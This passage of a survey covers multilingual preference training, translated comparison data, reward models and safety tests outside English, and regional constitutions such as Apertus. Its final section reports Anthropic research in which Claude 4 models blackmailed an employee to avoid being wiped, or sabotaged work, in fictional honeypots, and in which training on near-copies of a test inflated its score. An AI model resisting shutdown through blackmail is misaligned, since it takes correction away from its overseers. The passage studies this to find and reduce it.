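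The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in every language. The researchers kept the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair, ran DPO with an added term for imitating the preferred answer, and then repeated the whole process. Across the five languages, the average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7% to 26.4%. The length-corrected win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%, so a little more than half of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

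### Swahili and Bengali

Yang and colleagues repeated the training with Thai, Bengali and Swahili. These win rates have no correction for length.

| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

The model improved in every language, but by 15 points in Thai and only three in Swahili. Swahili was its weakest language at the start. Its training pairs came from its own answers, so it also had the least to learn from in Swahili, where even the best of ten answers may have been poor.

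A Korean group got less encouraging results from ordinary DPO. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-5 model to translate 3,000 English comparisons into five languages. They fine-tuned three base models on the data, then tested whether DPO improved them further. It improved all three in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, with length-corrected win rates of 51% to 65% over the fine-tuned versions, but made all three worse in Swahili and Bengali.

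The researchers also tried a method of their own that ranks four answers to each prompt. The preferred answer in the target language comes first, followed by the preferred English answer, the rejected answer in the target language and the rejected English one. Four answers make six pairs, and the loss adds them up:

loss = sum over the six pairs of weight × −log sigmoid(s_higher − s_lower)

Each s is the score DPO would give the answer, and the weight is larger for mistakes that affect the ranking more. Training also includes a term for imitating the top answer. This approach teaches the model to reply in the right language and lets it use the English pair as a guide to quality.

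The table shows each preference-trained model's win rate against the fine-tuned version of the same model, as judged by a GPT-5 model. Values below 50% mean that preference training made the model worse. The reading column shows each DPO-trained model's score on a four-option multiple-choice test of Swahili comprehension, where guessing would score 25%.

| Base model | Swahili reading | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, ranking | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, ranking |
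|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |

Llama 2 could hardly read Swahili, and neither method improved its Swahili answers. Llama 3 read it better, and the ranking method clearly improved its answers. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the idea that preference training works only if the model already has some command of the language.

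Another, simpler cause of DPO's failure is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' logarithms. In the earlier DPO example, the logarithm for the preferred answer rose to 2 while the one for the rejected answer fell to −3, for a loss of 0.47. Values of −1 and −6 give the same loss, even though the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that in Llama 3, DPO had widened the gaps without making the preferred answers much more likely, while the ranking method had done both.

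Yang's group also used DPO on Llama 3 but saw gains in Swahili and Bengali, so the two studies seem to disagree about these languages. However, Yang's group started from a model that had been fine-tuned and preference-trained only on English data, while the Korean group compared its results with models already trained to write in the target language. Ordinary fine-tuning in Bengali or Swahili might therefore have produced some of the gain in the 2025 study.

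### What translation loses

Machine translation is popular because it turns one set of English comparisons into twenty sets within days. But the questions still come from English speakers, and translating the same 3,000 pairs into more languages adds no new ones. The answers can also be a poor fit. If the preferred answer about the wine stain is to avoid the dryer and buy a certain brand of stain remover, a fluent Swahili translation is of little use to someone who dries shirts on a line and can't buy that brand. The label shows only that the English answer was better for an English speaker.

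Translation can also damage the text. Canadian researchers who prepared Cantonese prompts for a joint government test had to correct the machine translations heavily, because they kept switching to Mandarin and simplified characters. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report this and also note that English names left in a translated prompt turn it into a mixture of two languages. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, writes that translation can also lose slang, local euphemisms, and religious and political references. These often determine whether a request is harmful.

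The government testers also found that refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. A rater comparing answers in English could prefer a blunt refusal because it is clearer, and translating that comparison into Japanese would carry the preference over.

Some faults never appear in English comparisons, so a model trained only on those comparisons gets no practice in avoiding them. For example, a model asked a question in Korean may reply in English, as InstructGPT often did, or switch languages halfway through.

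Machine translation is usually worst for languages with little text online. These languages also have the fewest human comparisons, so developers working in them depend most on translation.

### Human comparisons in other languages

NVIDIA released one of the few open collections of human comparisons that go beyond English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English comparisons, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. Indonesian has the fewest, about 170. The 13 languages include no African language and no language of India.

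The annotators for this part came from Translated, a language services company, and had to be fluent in the language they judged. Three to five annotators independently compared each pair of answers and explained their choice in one or two English sentences. They were told to mark down answers in the wrong language. NVIDIA kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely.

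OpenAssistant is another open multilingual set, made by volunteers in 2023. The NVIDIA researchers consider it low in quality because it had few checks and weak models wrote its answers. They list seven other well-known general preference sets, all in English.

The new comparisons were useful even for English. A reward model trained only on the 13 other languages scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English test, while one trained on NVIDIA's English comparisons scored 79.9%. Making the worse answer longer lowered the multilingual reward model's accuracy by 6 points and the English one's by 25. The English reward model scored higher on another test, JudgeBench (73.7% to 69.4%), and produced a better policy in reinforcement learning. These results don't show how well either reward model judges answers in Korean or Polish.

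NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so its data is of little use to a developer who wants to teach safety in other languages. Collecting new comparisons is still feasible. At Lambert's 2026 price of $1 to $10 a label, 3,000 comparisons with three annotators each would cost $9,000 to $90,000. The developer may have more trouble finding enough fluent annotators than paying them.

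### AI judges and reward models outside English

Most of the results so far rely on AI judges, so the judges' reliability in other languages affects both training and the measurement of its outcome. Dang and colleagues checked their reward model against GPT-4 Turbo and found 87.3% agreement on average over 23 languages, about the same as in English. This is only partly reassuring, since two models can make the same mistakes.

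The joint government test compared a judge with people. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators from the institutes then reviewed its verdicts. Vij and colleagues report how often the two disagreed:

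| Judge and human disagreed | Languages |
|---|---|
| 19% | Japanese |
| 15% | Telugu |
| 11% | Mandarin |
| 7–9% | Farsi, French, Korean |
| 5% or less | English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay |

The ranking does not follow the amount of text available in each language. Japanese has far more than Kiswahili (Swahili), yet its disagreement rate was the highest. The annotators may explain part of the difference, since each institute handled its own languages and some may have been stricter than others. The Cantonese prompt set was also smaller and lacked the category that caused most disagreement elsewhere. In Korean, four human reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

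The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was a question about whether a lock of a named man's hair would do for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to put a warning in front of harmful advice.

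Reward models can also give different results from judges on whether training has worked. In the Korean study, an outside reward model gave Llama 2's Swahili answers a higher average score after the ranking method than before it (−2.2 against −2.9), but the GPT-5 judge chose the earlier version 56% of the time. The two evaluations used different prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other, though a developer who saw only one might draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who reads Swahili would have to compare the answers to determine whether they had improved.

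The institutes changed their procedure for a later test of agents in nine languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they used two judge models instead of one and translated the judges' instructions into the language of the task.

### Safety training in low-resource languages

Harmful requests test something narrower than general quality, and here the gap between languages was once very wide. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, gave GPT-4 the same harmful requests in 18 languages. They sorted its answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant, and calculated

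harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless).

The rate was between 0% and 2% in nine high-resource languages, such as Chinese and Turkish, and between 25% and 38% in nine low-resource languages, such as Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. The formula leaves out irrelevant answers, which GPT-4 gave in 18% to 35% of low-resource cases.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by training Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table also includes Meta's chat version of the model.

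| Harmful rate | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translated data | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning followed by RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate by 20 points in the first group and by 10 in the second. (The paper gives 23 points for the first group, apparently calculated from the wrong starting figure.) RLHF then undid much of the progress because the reward model was inaccurate. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. The second figure is about what guessing would produce, so reinforcement learning with this reward model can't teach the policy anything useful in low-resource languages.

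Shen and colleagues conclude that safety training is limited by pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in these languages. Their data give this some support, since the model was about equally harmful in both groups before safety training, and the same amount of safety data then helped one group much more than the other. The earlier paper *All Languages Matter* (2023) also found that Llama 2's chat version did worse than the open model Vicuna in English but better in other languages, which it attributes to Llama 2's stronger pretraining.

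However, a direct test gave this explanation only weak support. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on many languages. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in high-resource ones. Both fell by 2.4 points, so the extra pretraining did not narrow the 13.2-point gap between them.

Translation errors could also account for part of the result. One fairly small model translated the training data and the test prompts, then translated the answers back into English for GPT-4 to grade. If it translates Kamba or Igbo badly, the model being trained learned from garbled examples and GPT-4 graded garbled answers. The researchers acknowledge this noise and had no budget for human checks.

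The harmful rate also doesn't reflect that, after fine-tuning, only 28% of Llama 2's answers in low-resource languages were relevant to the request. If 70.6% of those were harmful, then about 20% of all answers were harmful, slightly less than in high-resource languages (about 22%). The model's main problem in Hausa was that it could not hold a conversation. A model that learned to do so without better safety training would give more harmful answers.

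### Safety tests in 2025 and 2026

The government test found much smaller gaps. Human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's, and results in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of English. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards, especially outside English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm, so the choice of model can matter more than the language.

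Safeguards were also somewhat weaker in Japanese and Mandarin than in English. A shortage of pretraining text is unlikely to explain this, since both languages have plenty. On privacy, however, English scored below the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Most of these figures come from a single run per language with few annotators, and they are getting old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and finds no joint test published by the institutes after the one on agents in July 2025.

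In a small test from September 2026, Gaikwad gave another open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 75 harmful requests in English and in each of five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 (9.3%) across the 375 requests in the other languages, ranging from 5 in Tagalog to 8 each in Swahili and Bengali. The difference from English is too large to be chance, but a 1-billion-parameter classifier labelled the answers and no speaker of the languages checked them. The unsafe labels could therefore reflect weak safeguards, bad translation or classifier errors.

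The models, prompts and graders all differ, so the drop from GPT-4's 25–38% to these lower figures doesn't establish a trend. The newer results do show that a gap as large as the one found in 2024 is not inevitable.

### When to buy comparisons and when to change the model

More preference data should help when a model understands a language but answers badly, for example in stilted, translated-sounding prose or in the wrong language. In both cases the model can already produce the better answer and needs to learn to choose it. Cohere's results suggest that a developer can get most of the gain with data in only a few varied languages. The weaker safeguards in Japanese and Mandarin are probably the same kind of problem, but to fix them the developer needs comparisons from native speakers, since an AI judge may approve the unsafe answers.

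Preference data can do little for a model that scores near chance on a reading test or gives irrelevant answers most of the time, as Llama 2 did in Swahili and Hausa. Such a model needs more and better pretraining text. Few small developers can pay for that, so most would realistically have to start from a different model.

Llama 3's results in Swahili and Bengali fall in between. Ordinary DPO on translated pairs made the model worse, while the ranking method made it better with the same 3,000 comparisons. A poor first run is therefore weak evidence that the model can't improve in a language.

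A developer can find out much of this before training. Native speakers could label 200 pairs of the model's own answers for $200 to $2,000 at Lambert's prices, and the developer could check the reward model against their labels. With 200 pairs the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a reward model that is right 63% of the time from one that does no better than chance. If the reward model does no better than chance, reinforcement learning in that language will waste computing and may undo earlier safety training, as it did for Llama 2.

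## Principles written for one group, country or profession

A model can write fluent Swahili and still give advice that its users find rude, evasive or out of place. Bai and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had chosen Anthropic's 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research. They wanted a wider range of people to rework the list, and developers to adapt it to each model's use and location. Researchers have since written principles for groups of annotators, for Switzerland and for mental-health chatbots. They did this quickly, but found it much harder to show that the principles had changed a model as intended.

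### Extracting principles from people's choices

A developer who doesn't know what a group wants can try to infer it from the group's past choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run Anthropic's method backwards. They start with comparisons that people have already labelled and search for the constitution c, a list of at most n principles, that maximizes

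agreement(people's choices, a model's choices when it follows c).

Suppose an annotator preferred three sentences about the wine stain to a full page. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more concise response". It does this for every comparison, which produces many near-duplicates, so the software groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random. The model then applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons. For each pair, it votes for one of the answers or marks the principle as irrelevant. The software drops principles that hurt accuracy or apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the others by

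correct votes − incorrect votes.

The top few principles, usually five, become the constitution. The voting step matters most. When the researchers skipped it and picked principles at random, agreement in one test fell from 66% to 41%.

They also applied the method to PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people judged answers from 21 models, largely on values and controversial topics. They compared two groups of annotators born in different regions. GPT-4o chose between the answers once with each group's principles in its prompt and once with none.

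| Principles in the prompt | Agreement with group A (30 pairs) | Agreement with group B (80 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| From group B | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| None | 58.3% | 57.1% |

Group A's principles favoured concise answers, while group B's often favoured more detail. This would explain why group A's principles did worse than guessing on group B's choices. However, the researchers had too few pairs to set some aside for testing, so they tested each constitution partly on the pairs it came from. The gain over a prompt with no principles was about six pairs out of 30 for group A and three or four out of 80 for group B.

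Findeis and colleagues also used only pairs in which group A had chosen the answer from the model Mistral 7B or group B had rejected the answer from Llama 2 7B. Earlier research had found that group A ranked Mistral 7B higher than other people did, and that group B ranked Llama 2 7B lower. With these pairs, a principle could score well by picking out one model's style. The result may explain each group's taste in models, but it is poor evidence about the groups' values. The researchers warn that very different constitutions can fit the same choices, and that a good fit doesn't show why people made those choices.

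A test on separate data gives better support for the method. The researchers reversed the labels in a set of ordinary human preferences, extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time when given the principles and 27% without them. A short text can therefore change a capable judge's choices on new pairs, even against its usual preferences. The researchers did not train a chatbot with such a judge.

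Extracted principles can also include the annotators' biases. A principle favouring answers that are "overly lengthy" matched 58% of the PRISM choices to which it applied. But a developer can find and remove a written principle much more easily than a bias in a reward model's weights.

### Apertus and the Swiss charter

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open model in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), describes how the team wrote a Swiss AI Charter, which has 11 articles over a little more than two pages and is based on values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. One article requires that people keep control of decisions and that the model not encourage unhealthy dependence.

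The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. The smallest share reported, 0.5%, would be less than one person in a sample of that size, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Among respondents with an opinion, between 92.6% and 99.4% approved of each article. But the survey had no comparison group abroad, and people in most countries would probably approve of clear answers, verified facts and preventing harm. Respondents considered the article on collective decision-making, which has the most obvious link to Swiss politics, among the less important.

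For training, the team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to pick out prompts whose answers depend on ideology. It agreed with human labels 73% of the time, while pairs of human labellers agreed with each other 66% of the time. Adding prompts from PRISM and a collection of toxic prompts brought the number of controversial prompts to 72,698, or 16% of the total. An existing Skywork reward model scored answers to the remaining prompts without using the Charter.

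Qwen3-32B also judged the answers to controversial prompts. It read the whole Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9, and the team averaged the ratings by their probabilities, as Google had done in direct RLAIF. The training method, quantile reward policy optimization, converts each score into a rank R, the share of ten reference answers from Apertus itself that scored no higher. It then minimizes

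loss = [ R − β · log Z − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]²

where Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1). With the average setting of β, about 0.03 after an adjustment for length, the loss is zero for a top-ranked answer when it has become 33 times as likely as before. An answer with an R of 0.8 should become about 24 times less likely. Training therefore favours only answers at roughly the 90th percentile or above.

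Some of the answers to be scored came from models told to adopt a persona based on the Charter, and 226 of the 4.2 million supervised training examples followed its principles. The team also put a summary of the Charter in the recommended system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation.

To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse in several steps and tested whether the scores ranked the versions in the right order. Since the same model wrote and graded the versions, the test shows that its scoring was consistent, but not that a Swiss reader would agree with it. The 70B model scored 67.2% on the team's SwitzerlandQA benchmark, but this measures regional knowledge, and a model can answer questions about Swiss referendums correctly without following the Charter.

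### Where the second version's charter gains came from

Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. Public AI, the organization that hosts the model internationally, says in its announcement, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), that the new version follows the document, now called the Apertus Charter, more closely. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the charter score rose by 22.5 points for the 8B model and 21.3 for the 70B model during ordinary DPO. The judges in that stage scored helpfulness and other general qualities without reference to the Charter. Much of the Charter is about giving accurate, useful and polite answers, so training that improves answers in general probably raises the score too.

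A further stage did use the Charter. The model answered 8,354 English safety prompts, and Qwen3.6-27B, given each answer and the Charter, wrote advice on improving the answer. The model then learned by self-distillation, as in Baseten's experiment, except that the copy scoring each word was given this advice instead of the constitution.

Only the released 8B model went through this stage. In early trials, the stage had made the 70B model worse at mathematics, and the team found after the release that mismatched tokenizer settings had caused this. With the settings fixed, the stage raised the 70B model's charter score by only 2.4%. Most of the released 70B model's measured improvement therefore came from training that would have been much the same for a developer in any country.

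### Specific principles for mental-health chatbots

A profession often has written guidelines that a developer can turn into principles. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) derived four principles from research on language models in mental health and compared them with four vague ones. The vague version of one principle was to "ensure access to critical resources", while the specific version told the model to include relevant crisis resources and named the US 988 lifeline.

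They trained Llama 3.2 1B once with each set, using 5,000 rows of clinical conversations. The model criticized and revised its own answers and also chose between pairs of them. Trained evaluators then scored each version's answers to 100 questions, giving up to 10 points for each of five guidelines.

| Model | Response in critical situations (out of 10) | Total (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, no principles | 1.06 | 13.74 |
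| 1B, four vague principles | 1.78 | 18.29 |
| 1B, two vague and two specific | 1.25 | 19.45 |
| 3B, no principles | 2.02 | 19.92 |
| 1B, four specific principles | 2.69 | 24.08 |

Specific principles raised the total score by 5.8 points, or 32%, compared with vague ones. The comparison is fairly well controlled, because the model and the source of the training data were the same. Part of the gain may come from overlap between the principles and the test, since one of the five guidelines awards points for providing crisis resources.

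The comparison with the 3B model is much less certain. Lyu and colleagues call it preliminary, although they also conclude that principled training can overcome limits of scale. Only the 1B model had trained on clinical conversations, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the principles from that of the extra training. A 3B model trained in the same way might still have outperformed the 1B model. The researchers also report no error bars. In critical situations, the mixed set of principles scored below the vague set, which suggests that small differences in the table could be noise.

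Even the best model scored only 2.69 out of 10 in critical situations. That was an improvement on a very weak starting point, but it gives a clinic no reason to trust the model with a suicidal patient.

### The cost of the text and of everything else

Replacing the 988 lifeline in the principles with another country's number takes a minute, but the developer must then retrain the model and check that it gives the new number when someone needs it.

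| Step | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Extracting and testing principles from 65 comparisons | about $2 in model fees |
| Consultation | Survey on the Swiss charter | 163 residents |
| Retraining | Charter stage for Apertus 1.5 8B | 256 GPU hours, or about $500 at $2 an hour |
| Local evaluation | Mental-health test | 100 questions and 500 scores per model |

The $500 covers a short final stage on a model that already followed instructions well. The DPO stage before it took up to 1,152 GPU hours for the 8B model and 6,912 for the 70B model. Repeating that stage for the 70B model would cost a developer up to about $14,000 per country.

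Consultation costs more if the public helps to write the principles. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to design constitutions, outlines how Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants proposed rules and voted on them, and the researchers grouped the popular ones and rewrote them as principles before training a model. Four researchers worked on turning the public's statements into principles, while one trained the models and ran most of the evaluations. These numbers don't show how many hours each person spent, but consultation clearly took substantial staff time. Voting also favours majorities, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out, so a small group could end up with principles it rejects.

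Local evaluation can be slow as well as expensive. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models with two instruments from Swiss politics and found that their apparent political bias depended on the instrument. One check compared models' positions with the results of Swiss popular votes. A model may have memorized the results of older votes, so the fairest test uses votes held after its release. Only eight had been held since the release of Cohere's Command A, which matched the result in six. A larger test would have required waiting for more votes, whatever the budget.

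### Editable principles and the judge that reads them

Written principles reduce the need for new labels when the objective changes, and people can also read and debate them. Thousands of labels record which answers annotators preferred, but not why. A Swiss hospital could object to a particular sentence in a constitution and propose a new one.

The usual reply is that the new sentence has no effect until a judge model applies it, and that the model's training affects how it does so. Findeis and colleagues' results support this. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the principles that had worked for GPT-4o on the reversed labels, it agreed with those labels only 39% of the time, compared with 36% without the principles. Anthropic's Claude models followed a constitution written by GPT-4o better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, but not as well as GPT-4o did.

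The choice of judge also affected Apertus. The 8B model reached a win rate of 73.2% for following the Charter when it wrote the advice on its own answers, compared with 67.4% when Qwen wrote it. Xu and colleagues still chose Qwen because the model's own advice lowered its performance in mathematics by about 3%.

Imanol Schlag, who co-leads Apertus, argues that whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals, and that countries shouldn't leave this to foreign companies. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026) also says that Apertus learned its behaviour from open models that judged answers by the Charter, without direct human feedback. But the judge named in both technical reports comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company, so a foreign company's model determined how the Swiss researchers' rules applied in each case.

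The rules can still be useful, since GPT-4o followed principles that went against its own preferences, but a developer can't rely on the text alone. As with a new language, a few hundred pairs labelled by people from the intended group would show whether the judge agrees with their labels more often when given the new principles. Adapting a constitution would therefore take some human labels, though far fewer than training a reward model from scratch.

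## Safety training on chat and behaviour in agents: Claude 4 and its successors

A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, for example by sending an email or running a program. Using a chat model as an agent therefore also tests whether its trained behaviour transfers. The Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in 2025, did badly on this test, sometimes blackmailing people or sabotaging their work in fictional dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training data that consisted almost entirely of chat, and they compare several remedies.

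### Fictional dilemmas as tests

In the best-known test, the model works as an email agent instructed to serve American interests. The emails show that an employee named Kyle is having an affair and that he is about to wipe the model with the approval of the organization's leaders. The model can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle stops the wipe. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call this kind of test a honeypot because the model has something to gain by misbehaving.

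Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the study. Models from other developers behaved similarly. In a typical run, the model acknowledged that its plan could count as blackmail, but reasoned that being wiped would permanently stop it from serving American interests.

### Three explanations

Anthropic considered three possible causes. Its safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

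Kutasov and colleagues now think the misbehaviour came largely from the gap in safety training coverage. Most of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary RLHF chat data without tool use, which had been enough when people used the models mainly for chat. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour rate fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though the rate was still quite high when it was called Claude. The difference fits the idea that the model had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of the Claude character, and treated the scenario as the start of a story about someone else.

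Better safety data reduced the misbehaviour, and so did changing what the model read about AI before its safety training. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which even the model without these changes improved. This is further evidence that Anthropic's safety rewards weren't teaching blackmail, because the blackmail rate should have risen if they had been.

This is good evidence against a faulty safety reward as the cause. It is much weaker evidence against a side effect of other training, because the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only harmlessness tasks. Good safety data might also work by outweighing a harmful influence from coding tasks, so its success does not show what caused the problem.

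### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, collected answers, and used a judge model to keep only those in which the AI behaved well. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour rate over the three tests only from 22% to 15%, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the tests.

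Many of the answers reached the right decision with little explanation. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ships had the chance to sabotage a competing system. The answer described the competitor's dangerous mistakes at length, then ruled out sabotage in a single sentence.

To get fuller answers, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt while the model was writing and removed it before training. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. It allowed the model to argue loudly against an unjust rule, but told it to leave the final decision to people. Training on these answers brought the rate down to about 3%. The model refused to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, so the improvement came from the reasons it gave. Cutting the sets to 8,000 transcripts each gave similar results. The reasons appeared in the visible answer because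 the researchers had turned off the model's separate step-by-step thinking.

The researchers also tried selecting answers with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF, which worked even less well than using the judge. They believe that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such situations. It had probably learned from comparisons of chat answers, which look quite different. The judge had an easier task because it only had to check whether the AI had misbehaved in the way the scenario invited. A developer who moves from chat to agents may therefore need new comparisons as well as new prompts, to keep the reward model from favouring the wrong answers.

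### Advice to people with a dilemma

Training data that look nothing like the test are more useful, because a better score is then stronger evidence of how the model will behave in other unfamiliar situations. The best such set is "difficult advice", in which a user faces a dilemma and the model only gives advice.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid needs staff approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network. Attacks have become too fast for this, so the architect asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. The model declines to give a number, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. It asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting software act alone only when the effects are small and easy to reverse.

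The pipeline for producing these conversations has six steps:

1. The researchers divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Claude invents situations in which someone needs help with a hard and fairly serious problem.
3. Claude drafts the prompt.
4. Claude reviews the prompt and rewrites it, for example to remove background that a real user would leave out.
5. Claude writes an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
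6. Claude rereads the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good actions with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
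| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies, with about 28 times less text. When the researchers left out the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. When they left out the prompt rewrite instead, it was 2%, which may differ from the full pipeline's rate only by chance. So training on chat about ethical problems did little by itself, and nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

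The final rewrite resembles the revision step of the original Constitutional AI, except that the model is given a section of the constitution instead of one short principle. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data used to train it, so there was no need for a stronger teacher model, as with the small model in Baseten's experiment.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price of Anthropic's newest model as $40 per million output tokens. At that price, 3 million tokens of this kind of text would cost $120 and 85 million would cost $3,400. The real bill would be several times higher, because the pipeline writes most texts twice and processes the constitution repeatedly, but a small developer could still afford it. The many rounds of testing that led to this pipeline would cost far more.

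### Sonnet 4.5 and the limits of a good score

A test with a few scenarios is useful only if a model's behaviour in them resembles its behaviour elsewhere. Training on near-copies of those scenarios makes that less likely. The model learns what to do when someone is about to wipe it, and its score improves even if it would still misbehave in a different kind of dilemma. The developer then has a worse model than the score suggests and can no longer rely on the test to detect the problem.

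Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this. Training on near-copies did not improve results on a broader automated assessment kept separate from training. The model trained on difficult advice scored best overall on an older version of that assessment.

Anthropic had already trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on near-copies. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models. On the blackmail test alone, these models would have looked about equally safe.

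Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. This result means little for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on near-copies of the test. It is better evidence for later models, though their pretraining text may include descriptions of the test, which has become famous. The researchers used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for most experiments partly because Anthropic had pretrained both before it published the test. They still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to a particular jailbreak.

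### Documents and stories about the constitution

If difficult advice works because it teaches reasons, teaching the whole constitution might work too. Anthropic therefore took pretrained models and, before any chat training, trained them on documents about the constitution. Claude wrote these as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and open-ended discussions, some neutral or critical. To keep them varied, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted several documents for each subtype. A new copy of Claude then edited every draft, and a scoring step removed those that did not fit the constitution.

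The model learned the content better from documents than from conversations with the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model has already learned to pick up facts from documents, while chat may teach it that an assistant invents answers about itself.

The models in these experiments had only general chat training after the documents, so they started from a much higher rate of misbehaviour than Sonnet 4. The model blackmailed in 65% of runs without the documents, and in 19% with a large set that emphasized positive stories about AI. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased a related set to 350 million tokens. At the same $40 per million tokens, that much text would cost at least $14,000. A rate of 19% is still far too high, so documents can't replace the other safety training.

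In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None was written to resemble the honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories showed an AI setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm, and they narrated its thoughts. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

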